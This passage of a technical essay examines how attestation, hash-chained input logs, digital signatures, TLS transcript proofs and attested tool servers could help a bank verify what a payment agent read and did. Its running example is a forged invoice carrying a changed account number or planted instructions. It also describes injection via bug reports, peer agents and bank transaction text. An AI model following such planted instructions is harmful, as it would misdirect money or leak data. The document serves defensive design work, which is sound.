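DIALED is practical because the operations it attests, such as delivering one dose, have few inputs, whereas an agent may read hundreds of documents and tool results in one run.

### Would these methods work for an agent?

None of these three papers discusses language models, so this answer is an inference from how the models work. Many are dense transformers, in which every token (a word or part of a word) passes through all the weights. The processor therefore runs nearly the same sequence of multiplication instructions whatever the text is about, although the numbers it multiplies change.

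Suppose the paying agent reads either the genuine invoice or a copy with a different account number of the same length. The path hash for reading the document would be the same in both cases, and so would the loop counts, which depend on how much text the model reads and writes. The syringe pump's loop counts revealed the dose, which was what mattered, but the agent's would reveal the length of the invoice and not the account number.

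Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their weights, so the path through the model varies with the text. But nobody knows which paths are legitimate, so a verifier would have nothing to compare an observed path with.

The checks on data would not help much either, because these methods detect a machine that departs from its program, and an agent that follows a planted instruction is still running its program. No memory has overflowed, and no variable has changed except through the program's own code. If a verifier re-ran the agent with the same inputs and random numbers, the re-run should produce the same fraudulent payment.

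Path attestation is more promising at the level of tool calls. The paying agent should open the invoice, get the exchange rate, read the procurement agent's message and order the transfer. If planted text makes it skip the procurement message or email the supplier list to a stranger, the sequence changes and a verifier could notice. But the sequence stays the same if the text changes only the account number.

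Listing the acceptable sequences would also be hard for an agent with more varied work. With ten tools and twenty calls, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, before counting the arguments of each call. A company could allow only a few of them, but it would then lose much of the flexibility that made it choose an agent over a conventional program.

### Attesting properties of a program

Another approach was to attest to what a program does rather than which file a machine runs. In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) observed that a hash of a program gives no information about its state at run time or the properties of its input. They proposed running programs inside a trusted virtual machine, a layer of software like the one that executes Java programs. Conventional attestation covers this layer, which then monitors the program and attests to properties that the remote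 party asks about, which can include properties of the input. The remote party can also send its own code to test for these properties.

A scaffold could do the same for the paying agent by attesting that the account number was on the approved list when the agent ordered the transfer. The bank wouldn't need to see the invoice. But this only works for properties that code can test, such as whether the amount is below 10,000 francs. With current methods, code can't test whether the document misled the model.

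*Logical Attestation* (Sirer, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2011) describes Nexus, an operating system built around statements of this kind, and raises the same objection to hashes taken when a program starts. Each statement has the form "P says S", where P is whoever vouches for the claim S. This form records who is responsible for a claim without treating the claim as true. To open a protected file, for instance, a program presents a set of these statements and a proof that together they satisfy the file owner's policy.

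Sirer and colleagues distinguish three reasons to trust a program. Trust is axiomatic when someone declares the program trustworthy, for example by approving its hash. It is analytic when examining the program shows that it cannot do certain things. It is synthetic when someone changes the program or its surroundings so that it cannot take harmful actions. In Nexus, a reference monitor can provide synthetic trust by intercepting everything a process sends or receives, then changing or blocking it.

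Measuring an agent's weights gives only axiomatic trust. Analytic trust is not achievable for the model, though it may be possible for parts of the scaffold. Synthetic trust seems the most useful, and the scaffold's 10,000-franc limit on transfers is a simple example.

Nexus also deals with facts that go out of date. A signed statement of the current time would soon be false, but anyone holding it could still present it. Nexus therefore uses authorities, which are processes that answer yes or no when asked whether a claim is currently true. The recipient cannot pass the answer on as proof. The paying agent's scaffold could ask a rate service in the same way whether the euro is now worth between 0.93 and 0.95 francs. That would prevent the reuse of an old answer, but the scaffold would still depend on the service being right.

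### A message filter between two networks

*Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system that combines these ideas. It passes emails from a restricted network to a more open one. One process takes in a message, a second rewrites parts of it, a third approves or blocks it, and a fourth sends it out. Like an agent, the system is built to handle text that nobody could have measured in advance.

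Two of the paper's five design maxims concern this problem directly. The first is to restrict how programs interact, so that the property being attested depends only on a small, measurable part of the machine. SELinux rules stop messages from skipping a stage, and IMA prevents a stage from starting if its code has changed. The attestation covers both sets of rules, the four programs and their configuration files. A remote party therefore learns that messages must pass through the approved filter, but not whether the filter judges each one correctly.

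The second maxim is to handle each untrusted input in a fresh, short-lived process. A malicious email might still subvert the process that reads it, but that process ends after one message and cannot mishandle the next. The Linux kernel has to keep running, so it is checked repeatedly for signs of tampering instead.

Thomas and colleagues built the system and attacked it by replacing its programs, altering its start-up files and loading a malicious module into the kernel. The defences blocked or exposed these attacks. Attesting every 15 seconds reduced the number of messages the system processed by 1.3 per cent. The security claims exclude attackers who modify the hardware, who can corrupt the machine at exactly the right moment during an attestation, or who design their attack around known weaknesses in the measuring tools. The last exclusion matters because the team showed that a corrupted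 kernel could switch off IMA and allow a fake measuring program to run.

They also considered running the filter in a TEE. This would separate it better from the rest of the machine, but they point out that Linux is just as vulnerable to harmful inputs inside a TEE as outside one.

A company could apply the second maxim to its paying agent by starting each invoice with an empty context and no notes from earlier runs. A forged invoice could then affect only its own payment, but the agent would also lose anything useful it would have remembered. The maxim is harder to follow within a single payment because the agent has to consider the PDF, the exchange rate and the procurement message together, so a planted sentence in one of them can still change what it does with the other two.

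## What is gained by recording every input in the evidence?

The simplest remedy for unmeasured inputs is to record them. The scaffold hashes each tool result, document and message as it adds it to the context, and the machine includes the final digest in its evidence. A verifier can then confirm which text the agent read, which makes it hard for an operator to lie about the run afterwards. But the verifier still has no reference value to compare that text against, so recording alone does not stop the agent from following a malicious input and paying a thief.

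### Building the log

The scaffold keeps a running hash. Each time something new enters the context, it computes

h(t) = H(h(t−1), source, content, time)

starting from a fixed value h(0). The paying agent's run might produce four values:

- h(1) = H(h(0), supplier's email address, invoice PDF, 09:00)
- h(2) = H(h(1), exchange-rate tool, "0.94", 09:01)
- h(3) = H(h(2), procurement agent, "goods received", 09:02)
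- h(4) = H(h(3), paying agent, order to transfer 4,512 francs, 09:03)

The last entry is an output, which the scaffold includes so that the log shows which payment followed from the three inputs. The scaffold then combines h(4) with the bank's nonce n and places the digest in the evidence's field for application data:

E = Sign_k(H(M), H(n, h(4)))

This field holds only a few dozen bytes, so the documents must be sent separately. The bank's verifier receives them with their sources and times, recomputes the four hashes and compares the result with the signed hash. If the company has since replaced the PDF, h(1) will differ, and so will every later value. The comparison also fails if the company deletes or reorders entries.

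Without the log, the genuine invoice and the altered copy led to the same evidence. Now they lead to different evidence.

### Binding the log to the machine

A hash chain alone gives little protection against the machine's operator, who can replace the PDF, recompute all four values and sign the new result. According to AgenTrust's *cMCP* (2026), the documentation for a gateway that checks agents' tool calls, anyone who holds a software signing key can rebuild a valid log after the fact. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) observes that the usual tools for tracing agents assume a cooperative operator. If the signing key stays inside a TEE and the evidence covers the scaffold's code, the operator can't rewrite the log this way.

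The operator can also publish the digests. *Agent Flight Recorder* and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) propose anchoring them in a blockchain, which shows that the log existed by a certain date. The operator cannot change the log unnoticed afterwards, but could have falsified it before publishing the digest.

A log sent alongside evidence about a sound machine might come from a different machine, so sending the two together isn't enough. IETF's *RATS and Behavioral Evidence* (2026), a draft on using the two together, expressly defines no cryptographic binding between them. Sokolov built such a binding for what he calls an action evidence package, a signed record of an action, its inputs, tool calls and outcome, and who authorised it. He put the digest of the outcome and a fresh nonce into the application-data field of a quote, the TPM's signed statement.

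Three of his four cases were described earlier. The good run received the verdict "Attested", the changed model digest "Contested" and the replayed quote "Expired". In the fourth, he presented a forged outcome with the quote from the good run, and the check rejected it because the outcome did not match the signed data. The experiment used an emulated TPM and a synthetic package, and it bound only the outcome. Covering the inputs would require a digest of the whole log, such as h(4).

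The appraiser in that experiment was a minimal stand-in. In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) repeated the work with Veraison, an open-source verifier. He extended the outcome's digest into a TPM register and used the application-data field only for the nonce. Veraison rejected a swapped outcome and a damaged signature but accepted an old quote replayed in a new session. Its code for this type of TPM evidence never compared the nonce in the quote with the one it had sent. It also copied the new nonce into its result, which made the old quote look fresh. An operator could have used this to pass off an earlier good state as the current one. After Sokolov added the comparison, Veraison rejected the replayed quote.

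The register also needed a reference value, so Sokolov gave Veraison the digest of the correct outcome beforehand. A bank can't do that for an invoice that nobody has written yet, so its verifier has to compute the expected value from the log it receives, regardless of where the machine stores the digest.

### What a recorder can miss

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a recorder that can either subscribe to events that the scaffold emits or sit as a proxy on the path of the model and tool calls. Either way, it captures only the calls that reach it. The design keeps the log and the signing key out of reach of the agent's tools, so that the agent can't edit its own transcript.

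A proxy between the paying agent and its tools would record the exchange rate, but it could miss a note that the scaffold loads from memory or a message that the procurement agent leaves in a shared folder. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* lists unauthorised channels and incomplete capture of messages between agents among the problems it tries to address.

The safest place to record inputs is where the scaffold assembles the context, since everything the model reads passes through there. But the code that assembles the context must then be one of the measured components. A company that attests only a gateway in front of its tools gets trustworthy records of what passed through the gateway, but the agent may have read more than that.

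### What TRACE records

Several large companies have backed a common format for such records. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it would govern TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open specification contributed by OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute helped develop it.

The project's own page, *TRACE v0.1* (2026), contains a sample record for a payment-processing agent. The record has digests of the model's weights and the policy, the TEE's measurement, and a data class ("confidential"). Its "tool transcript" consists of a hash and a call count of three. No field holds the content of a document, a tool result or a message.

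cMCP, the reference implementation, uses a later version of the format that adds an entry for each call. The entry gives the tool's name, the data class and whether the policy allowed the call. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, describes the same scope: a record covers which tools the agent called, how the policy decided each call and which policy was loaded. Covering the tool server's own response is future work. Siddique is OPAQUE's chief platform officer, so this is an admission by a developer of the format.

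TRACE could therefore show the bank that the paying agent called the exchange-rate tool under the approved policy, but the entry for that call would be the same whether the tool returned 0.94 or 9.4. The transcript's hash commits to the gateway's log. AgenTrust describes that log as a chain of calls and decisions, so the bank can't assume that it includes the tool's replies.

Infosecurity Magazine (2026) quotes OPAQUE's chief executive as saying that TRACE lets people prove what AI agents "actually did". That claim is fair for tool calls that pass through the gateway, but too strong if it includes the reasons for an action, because those depend partly on what the agent read.

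Two other formats, both drafts submitted to the IETF, cover content. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed record of messages, tool invocations and reasoning traces that can form part of attestation evidence. The Agent Audit Trail stores hashes of inputs and outputs instead of raw personal data. Because neither format is final, a bank that wants to know what an agent read would currently have to agree on a format with the company.

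### What the bank can do with a log

Suppose the supplier complains two weeks later that it was never paid. The bank obtains the log, checks it against the evidence and opens the PDF the agent read. If the PDF contains a stranger's account number, someone altered the invoice before the agent opened it. If it contains the supplier's real number, the fault lies with the agent or with something else it read. The bank can also compare the recorded exchange rate with published rates for 09:01 that day.

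The log narrows down who may be responsible but doesn't settle the question. The source field contains the address the scaffold received the file from, and a thief may have taken over the supplier's mailbox or forged its address. Only a signature or similar proof from the source could establish more.

Investigators can also search other logs for the altered PDF's digest to find every run that read the same file, though this works only for identical copies.

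The log protects both sides in a dispute. The company can't invent a forged invoice afterwards to excuse its agent's mistake, and the bank can't accuse the company of having done so. But this protection depends on the hardware. Siddique cites TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers used a device costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems. The attack requires physical possession of the machine, so a company that keeps its own server could in principle extract the key and sign any transcript it liked. A company that rents a machine in a cloud data centre would find this much harder.

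### Why recording is not appraisal

Appraisal needs a reference value. The company can supply one for documents it controls, such as its own payment rules, which then become measured components like any other. Nobody can supply one for a new invoice, so the verifier can see that the genuine PDF and the altered copy have different digests but can't tell from the digests which one is genuine.

Reading the content may help the bank's staff only a little, because the invoice amount of 4,800 euros and the account number look ordinary in the altered copy too. Sokolov acknowledges that action evidence packages do not by themselves prove that their contents are true or that the software that wrote them is honest. Attestation can address the software's honesty, but not whether the supplier really owns the account.

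The bank could test the recorded inputs, for example by looking up the account number in a list of approved suppliers. The assurance would then come from the list, and the scaffold could check the same list before paying, without sending the bank a log. Searching the log for planted instructions is less reliable, because the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues often got past published defences.

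One could also keep a list of digests of known malicious documents. An attacker would evade it by adding a space.

### Privacy and storage

To check an input, the verifier has to obtain its content. An invoice may reveal prices that the company has agreed to keep secret, and an agent that handles email will have read personal messages. A digest is only 32 bytes, but someone has to store the original documents for as long as a dispute might arise.

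*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) recommends logging hashes of a tool's parameters and outputs instead of the raw content, so that the log stays auditable without exposing private data. Hashing hides long documents that nobody could guess, but it hides short answers poorly. An exchange rate with two decimals between 0.01 and 9.99 has only 999 possible values, so anyone who knows the other fields can compute the hash for each value and see which one matches the log.

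Adding a random number, called a salt, prevents such guessing. The scaffold first hashes each item with its own salt and then puts that digest into the chain:

d(t) = H(salt(t), content(t))

h(t) = H(h(t−1), source, d(t), time)

The company can now show the bank the invoice and its salt, and give only the digests of the exchange rate and the procurement message. The bank can still recompute the chain. It learns nothing about the content of the two hidden items, though it can see where they came from and when they arrived.

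If the company keeps the documents, it can lose them or deliberately destroy them, and nobody can reconstruct a document from its digest. The bank would still know from the digest that the agent had read something the company could no longer produce, and their contract could treat that as the company's fault.

### Replaying a run

An investigator with the full log may want to run the agent again. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a toolkit that offers this kind of replay for investigating incidents. But the second run may not end the same way, because a model usually draws each word at random from a probability distribution. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that the same weights can give different outputs for the same inputs.

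According to Sokolov, an exact replay would need a log that includes the sampling settings and the state of the random-number generator when the model began to write. It would also need the same numerical software and hardware, because computers round the results of additions and the order of the additions affects the rounding. With numbers rounded to three digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A graphics processor may add thousands of numbers in an order that varies from run to run. The differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and everything after that word may change too.

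The evidence ties the recorded payment order to the measured agent, however the model chose its words, so the bank can establish what happened without a replay. A replay is more useful for finding the cause. An investigator can run the agent a hundred times with the suspicious sentence in the invoice and a hundred times without it, and compare how often it pays the wrong account. Small differences between runs matter much less in this comparison, so the replay doesn't have to be exact.

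### Reviewing the log before the money moves

A log read two weeks later can't stop the payment, and by then the thief may have emptied the account. To allow an earlier review, the bank could hold each transfer to a new account for a day and release it only after someone at the company has phoned the supplier to confirm the account number. The evidence guarantees that the reviewer sees the same PDF the agent read, not a clean copy the thief has since put in its place.

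For this to work, the machine has to produce its evidence after the agent proposes the payment and before the bank releases it. By default, the cMCP gateway issues one record at the end of each session, which is too late, but Siddique notes that operators can configure it to issue one for every call. Sokolov mentions a related draft on "permit receipts", in which an issuer signs its approval before an action takes effect. Those receipts contain no evidence about the state of the machine, so the bank would need both the receipt and the machine's evidence.

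A delay helps only if the reviewer can discover the problem in time. A phone call will expose a false account number within minutes. One-sided delivery reports are harder to spot, because the log contains only the five documents the agent read, not the other five it should have read. Reviewers also cost money, so a company will probably reserve them for large or unusual payments and let the agent handle the rest.

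Some actions, such as a change to an internal database, can also be reversed, and the log then shows what to undo. An email that sends the supplier list to a stranger can't be recalled, and a cryptocurrency transfer like the one in the Grok case usually can't be reversed. Actions like these have to be reviewed before the agent takes them, which removes much of the speed that made the agent attractive.

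## What does a signature on a tool result or document show?

The log of the invoice run can't establish who issued the PDF. A digital signature would be better evidence. The supplier signs the file's digest with a private key s that nobody else has, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result:

σ = Sign_s(H(invoice))

Signatures let a verifier check a new invoice even though it has no reference value. The company can record the supplier's public key when the two first do business and pass that key to the bank. The bank's verifier can then use the key to check the signature on a new invoice.

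The bank wants to know four things about the invoice: who issued it (origin), whether anyone has changed it since (integrity), whether its contents are correct (truth), and whether a model can read it without picking up planted instructions (safety to read). A valid signature establishes the integrity of whatever it covers and, as long as the signer has kept the key secret, its origin. It doesn't establish truth or safety to read.

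### Email, files and web replies

Mail servers already routinely sign email under a standard called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The sender's server signs a hash of the message body together with selected headers, such as the sender's address and the subject. The domain's owner publishes the public key in the domain's records in DNS, the directory computers use to look up internet names. The signature still verifies after other servers forward the message, but it fails if a mailing list adds a footer.

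The supplier's PDF is an attachment, so the signature on the email covers it. But if the scaffold saves only the PDF, nobody can check that signature later. The log should contain the whole email and a copy of the public key, since domains replace their keys from time to time. The company also has to compare the signing domain with the one it has on file, because a thief can register a similar domain and send correctly signed email from it.

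C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, covers files such as photographs, videos and PDFs. The software that creates or edits a file attaches a manifest, which lists where the file came from and how it was edited, along with a hash of the content. The software, or the organisation using it, then signs the manifest. An exact copy of the file keeps its manifest, but a screenshot doesn't, and many websites strip the manifest when they process an upload. Agents usually extract the text from a PDF before the model reads it, and the extracted text has no manifest, so the scaffold has to check the signature before extracting the text.

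The RFC Editor's *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421) lets a server sign chosen parts of a web reply. To cover the body, the server has to put a digest of it in a header and sign that header. If an exchange-rate service forgot to do so, anyone could change the rate without breaking the signature. The service should also sign the relevant parts of the request. Otherwise the company could present a signed "0.94" that answered a request about a different currency. API Evangelist notes that these signatures stay attached to the message through proxies and storage, so the bank could still check one weeks later. But a service has to choose to sign its replies, and some current work concerns requests instead. An IETF draft uses signatures to let bots identify themselves to websites, which helps the website but gives an agent no assurance about what it reads there.

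A signed file can also contain parts that the signature does not cover. Unmitigated Risk (2025) describes how ConnectWise, which makes remote-access software, put configuration data in an unsigned field inside its signed programs. Someone could change that data without invalidating ConnectWise's signature on the program. A scaffold that checks a signature should therefore pass the model only the parts the signature covers.

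### Tools and peer agents

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a common format for tool calls and replies. Its July 2026 version requires every result to have a field marking it as complete or as a request for more input, but that field doesn't identify who produced the result. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes wrapping the existing messages in a signed envelope, with protection against replay. It is an individual's draft from August 2026, so a company can't expect its tools to support it.

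Some formats, such as Assay's *SPEC Tool Signing v1*, sign only the tool's definition, which includes the description a model reads to learn what the tool does. This protects against what Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* calls a "rug pull", in which someone silently changes the description of a tool that used to be safe. The signature doesn't cover the tool's results.

Agents often message each other using the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Version 1.0 lets an agent sign its card, a public description of its skills and how to reach it. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, signing is optional, but clients should verify any signature they find.

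The signature is part of the card, so a copy of the card can still be verified. AG2, a framework for building agents, verifies cards from a registry or a local cache as well as those it fetches directly. However, the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines messages and the files that agents hand over as separate objects from the card, so the signature on the procurement agent's card wouldn't cover its message that the goods have arrived.

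A guide published by the Agentic AI Foundation explains that the signature on a card also includes the web address where a client can fetch the key. An attacker who replaces the card can include his own address, so the client needs its own list of accepted signers.

Two agents can instead authenticate each other with certificates when they connect. Encryption Consulting, which advises companies on such certificates, claims that an attacker on the network then can't inject instructions into the task. This is true of an attacker between the two agents, but if the procurement agent has read a web page containing text planted by an attacker, it can still pass that text on through its authenticated connection.

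### Why TLS leaves nothing to show a third party

Almost every web service protects its connections with TLS, the protocol behind addresses that begin with "https". When the scaffold connects to the exchange-rate service, the server signs part of the opening exchange (the handshake) to prove its identity. The two sides then compute a shared secret key k, and each later message m carries a tag:

tag = MAC(k, m)

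MAC stands for message authentication code, a checksum, or tag, that nobody can compute without the key. The scaffold can trust a reply with a valid tag because only the server and the scaffold have the key, k. But the scaffold can't use the tag to prove to the bank what the server sent, because it could change the rate from 0.94 to 9.4 and compute a valid tag for the altered reply. The server's signature doesn't help, since it covers only the handshake. Microsoft's gateway has the same limitation because its "signed envelopes" use a shared key.

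If an agent runs in a TEE, k never leaves the TEE, and the measured scaffold checks the server's certificate and logs the reply, then the bank can rely on the log entry. *πCreds* (2026) takes this approach, with a single attestation that covers both fetching the data and the model's output. A bank that trusts the hardware needs no further proof of where the scaffold got the rate. The bank needs further proof if the agent runs on an ordinary server, or if the bank worries that the company has extracted the machine's attestation key.

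### TLS transcript proofs

A TLS transcript proof convinces an outsider that a server sent a particular reply, without any change to the server. The developers of TLSNotary, an open-source system of this type, TLSNotary (2025), trace the idea to a post on a Bitcoin forum in 2013. Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, gave a version for modern TLS that works as follows, with the scaffold as the prover and the bank as the verifier:

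1. The scaffold connects to the server, and the bank joins the handshake. They use secure multi-party computation, which lets two parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs to each other. Each ends up with a share of k, and neither has the whole key.
2. They jointly prepare the encrypted request. The server receives what looks like a normal request and answers it.
3. The scaffold commits to the encrypted reply, for example by sending it to the bank, so that it can't change the reply later.
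4. The bank releases its share of the key. The scaffold could now forge tags, but it is already committed to the real reply.
5. The scaffold reveals the reply or part of it. It can also give a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a statement such as "the rate is between 0.93 and 0.95" without disclosing anything else.

If the bank doesn't want to take part in every tool call, a notary can take part in its place and sign a statement about the session. The bank then has to trust the notary not to collude with the company, because together they could attest to a session that never happened. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) notes that the proof convinces only those who trust the verifier that witnessed the session. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) suggests splitting the notary's role among independent organisations or running the notary in a TEE.

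TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster method in which the verifier forwards the encrypted traffic between the scaffold and the server and keeps a copy. The scaffold has the whole key but can't alter the copy, and it later proves in zero knowledge that the copied traffic belongs to a genuine session. However, a company that could hijack the routing between the verifier and the server could insert a false reply, since it knows the key. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, therefore recommend the joint-key method when the stakes are high.

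TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives the total time for a 1 KB request and a 2 KB reply:

| Connection | Joint key | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

The joint-key method is slow mainly because the prover must upload about 30 MB before the handshake starts. An agent that made 200 such calls one after another over fibre would need 12 minutes with joint keys and a little over three minutes with a proxy. Hiding part of a reply also adds time. In TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026), a proxy session with a 51 KB reply took about 1.6 seconds when the prover revealed the whole reply and 4.6 seconds when it hid one byte.

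Grigor and colleagues reduced the delay by preparing the next connection while the current call was still running. In their tests on calls to language models, a direct call to Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 4.6 seconds on average, and a notarised one took 5.3 seconds. By the 32nd round the notarised call took 8.9 seconds, because each call sends the whole conversation again. The overhead was larger for a small, fast Mistral model, where the call time rose from 0.75 to 5.9 seconds.

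These delays are tolerable for a payment, but TLSNotary is not yet ready for production. PSE, the group that develops it, plans to release a version that is in the second half of 2026. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists support for TLS 1.2 only, and PSE has paused work on TLS 1.3. According to Allen and colleagues, companies already use other systems, including versions of DECO.

The bank hardly needs any of this for a public exchange rate, since it can look up the rate itself. A transcript proof is more useful for data behind a login. If the agent logs in to the supplier's customer portal and finds an unpaid invoice for 4,800 euros, the bank can't repeat the lookup without the company's password. A transcript proof would show the bank that the portal displayed the invoice. It wouldn't show that the company owes the money, because Zhang and colleagues assume an honest server.

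### Admitting only signed inputs

Security Point Break's *You Wouldn't Run Unsigned Code* (2026) argues that signing, which companies expect of software, is the missing foundation of trust in agents. Applied to inputs, the argument implies that nothing unsigned should enter the context.

This rule would stop the forged PDF only if the company also lists the signers it accepts. The thief doesn't have the supplier's key, but without a list he could create his own key and sign the PDF with it. Much of the protection therefore comes from the list, because an attack that anyone could attempt now requires a listed signer's key or cooperation.

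If the company relies on DKIM, a thief who takes over the supplier's mailbox gets around the rule, because the supplier's mail server signs his messages like any others. A separate key for invoices, kept for example on a card in the supplier's accounts department, would still stop him. The signature would still be valid if the supplier itself billed for goods it never delivered. It would at least prevent the supplier from later denying that it had issued the invoice, which makes it more useful in a dispute than the log alone.

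The company can also give the procurement agent a signing key so that the paying agent can reject messages from impostors. But if the procurement agent relies on a forged delivery note, it will sign a false message with the correct key.

The rule would also shut out most of what agents read. Probably very few web pages carry a publisher's signature, though there seems to be no reliable count. Browsers already accept pages served over TLS, so publishers have little reason to add a signature. Signatures are much more common on email, partly because Google and Yahoo have required DKIM from bulk senders since February 2024. An agent under this rule could process invoices from suppliers that had registered a key, but it couldn't research a new supplier on the open web. A company could relax the rule by sending payments that depend on unsigned documents to a human reviewer.

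### Signed by the service, written by a stranger

Suppose a coding agent reads a bug report on GitHub, and a correct transcript proof shows that the text came from github.com. The proof establishes that GitHub stored and delivered the text, but not that the error is real or that a model can safely read the report. Anyone with a free account could have written it, and IBM's testers planted their instructions in reports of this kind.

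An email can also carry a valid signature on text that an attacker wrote. In April 2025 the software developer Nick Johnson described a phishing message that Google's own servers had signed. The attacker had registered an application with Google and used the phishing text as its name. Google then sent an automatic security alert that included the name, and the attacker forwarded the alert to victims. The DKIM signature remained valid because nobody had altered the message.

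Even a bank's records can contain text written by a stranger. If bunq had signed the transaction list that its assistant read, the signature would have covered the phishing text in the description of the two-cent payment, because that description was a genuine part of the record.

A signature is more useful if it covers the author's name as well as the text. GitHub's replies include who filed a report and whether that person belongs to the project, so a scaffold could treat reports from outsiders differently. The agent then depends on GitHub to identify its users correctly, and on those users to keep their passwords safe.

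### What survives retrieval

Agents often find documents through a search index. The index splits each document into passages of a few hundred words and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's embedding. A publisher's signature covers the hash of the whole document, H(document), which can't be computed from a single passage, so an agent that receives only a passage can't use the signature to check it.

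The index could keep the signed original and report where each passage begins in it. The verifier would check the signature on the original and look for the passage there, but would need the whole document to do so. A publisher can avoid this with a Merkle tree. The publisher hashes each passage, hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, then signs that hash. To check one passage out of n, the verifier needs only about log₂ n other hashes. For a document with 1,024 passages, that is ten 32-byte hashes, or 320 bytes.

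An authentic passage can still mislead when it is read out of context. Suppose the supplier publishes a signed warning that begins, "Fraudsters are sending our customers the following message." The next passage quotes the message, which asks customers to pay into a new account. If the index returns only the second passage, its signature is still valid, and the agent may pay the fraudsters. Zhang and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which a dishonest prover reveals a fragment of a reply out of context. They propose proving that the fragment sits in the expected place, such as a field for the date of birth. This works for structured data, but ordinary prose has no such fields.

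Software can preserve provenance through any deterministic step. In Grigor and colleagues' system, a document describing the agent lists the hash of the code that extracts text from a server's reply. The verifier runs that code on the authenticated reply and checks that the output matches the text the agent used. The same method could work for the code that splits documents into passages.

A summary written by a language model is harder to check, because running the model again may produce different words. The publisher's signature does not cover the summary. The summariser can sign it, but the reader has to trust the summariser to have represented the document fairly. With *πCreds*, one attestation can tie the output to both the source and the model that processed it. This depends on evidence about the code that did the work, and an attested model can still leave out an important sentence.

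Signatures on individual documents also don't show what the index left out. The five complaints that mislead an agent about a good supplier could all carry valid signatures. If the company also kept a signed list of all twenty delivery reports, the scaffold could at least detect that fifteen were missing.

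## Does it help if the tool, the document index or the peer agent is itself attested?

A signature on an exchange rate identifies the service that sent it, but the service's software may have changed since the company last examined it. An attested data source runs in a TEE and also proves which code produced the answer, by supplying evidence that covers its code and is tied to that answer. The bank can therefore hold a reference value for the source, even though nobody can hold one for the answer.

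Attesting a remote tool gives the same assurance as pinning a tool on the agent's own machine. It also leaves the same weakness, because an attested source's output still depends on what the source reads.

### Town Crier

An early example is Town Crier, a research system from 2016. Its users were smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and can't fetch web pages themselves. It works as follows:

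1. A contract asks for a value from a named website, such as the price of a currency.
2. An ordinary program passes the request to code inside an SGX enclave.
3. The code in the enclave opens a TLS connection to the website, checks its certificate and extracts the value from the reply. The host carries the encrypted traffic but can't read or change it.
4. The enclave signs the request and the value with a private key s that never leaves it.

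The hardware's evidence ties the matching public key p to the approved code, and each answer then needs only an ordinary signature:

E = Sign_hardware(H(code), p)

σ = Sign_s(request, value)

A bank that has checked E once can check later answers with p alone.

Hacking Distributed's *town crier* (2017) described the system at its public launch as a secure data pipeline between websites and smart contracts, and invited readers to try it on coin prices. But the pipeline begins at the website, so if the site displays a price of 9.4 instead of 0.94, the enclave signs the wrong price.

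A similar service could help the paying agent if the agent runs on an ordinary server. Grigor and colleagues recommend such a "TEE proxy" for public data like price feeds, because it adds less delay than a notarised TLS session. They reserve notarised sessions for calls that involve a password or secret key. They built a trading agent that uses both methods. They assume that every outside service behaves as specified, so their guarantee does not cover a wrong price feed.

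Attestation is more valuable when the tool does more than fetch a number. Suppose the exchange-rate tool collects rates from three feeds and returns the median. If the feeds report 0.93, 0.94 and 9.4, the tool returns 0.94, and the bank knows from the evidence that the tool really did compare them. *RAGShield* (2026), which compares figures across government documents in a similar way, gives the number of bad sources such a comparison can tolerate as

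⌊(k − 1)/2⌋

out of k sources, or one feed in three. This assumes that the feeds fail separately. If two of them buy their data from the same wholesaler, one error there could change the median, and measuring the tool's code wouldn't reveal the shared supplier.

### Attested tool servers in 2025 and 2026

Many agents call remote tools through MCP. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, notes that MCP has no built-in way to check that a tool's implementation is unchanged since someone approved it. In one of its scenarios, a server loads its main code from an outside site, so the tool can change without an update to the server's own package.

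Some proposals use the word "attestation" for something weaker than hardware evidence. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026), each server publishes a signed document giving its identity and the sensitivity of the data it may handle. The agent's host checks the signature and allows calls only to listed tools, so a planted instruction couldn't make the agent use an unlisted tool that deletes a mailbox. But the signature doesn't cover the code the server is running, and Metere explicitly leaves the content that crosses the connection to other defences.

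*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to attestation, with a signed, logged record that includes a hash of each tool's dependencies. But the server signs its own record, so a dishonest operator could publish the hash of one program and run another.

*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo et al., 2026) requires fresh evidence about the server for risky calls. A verifier appraises the evidence, and another service issues a short-lived permit, called a lease, that names the server's program, the operation and the allowed parameters. A gate in front of the tool checks the lease immediately before each run. For high-impact operations, the company can also demand a receipt that ties the call to a digest of its result. The receipt would let the bank connect the "0.94" in the agent's log to the code that returned it.

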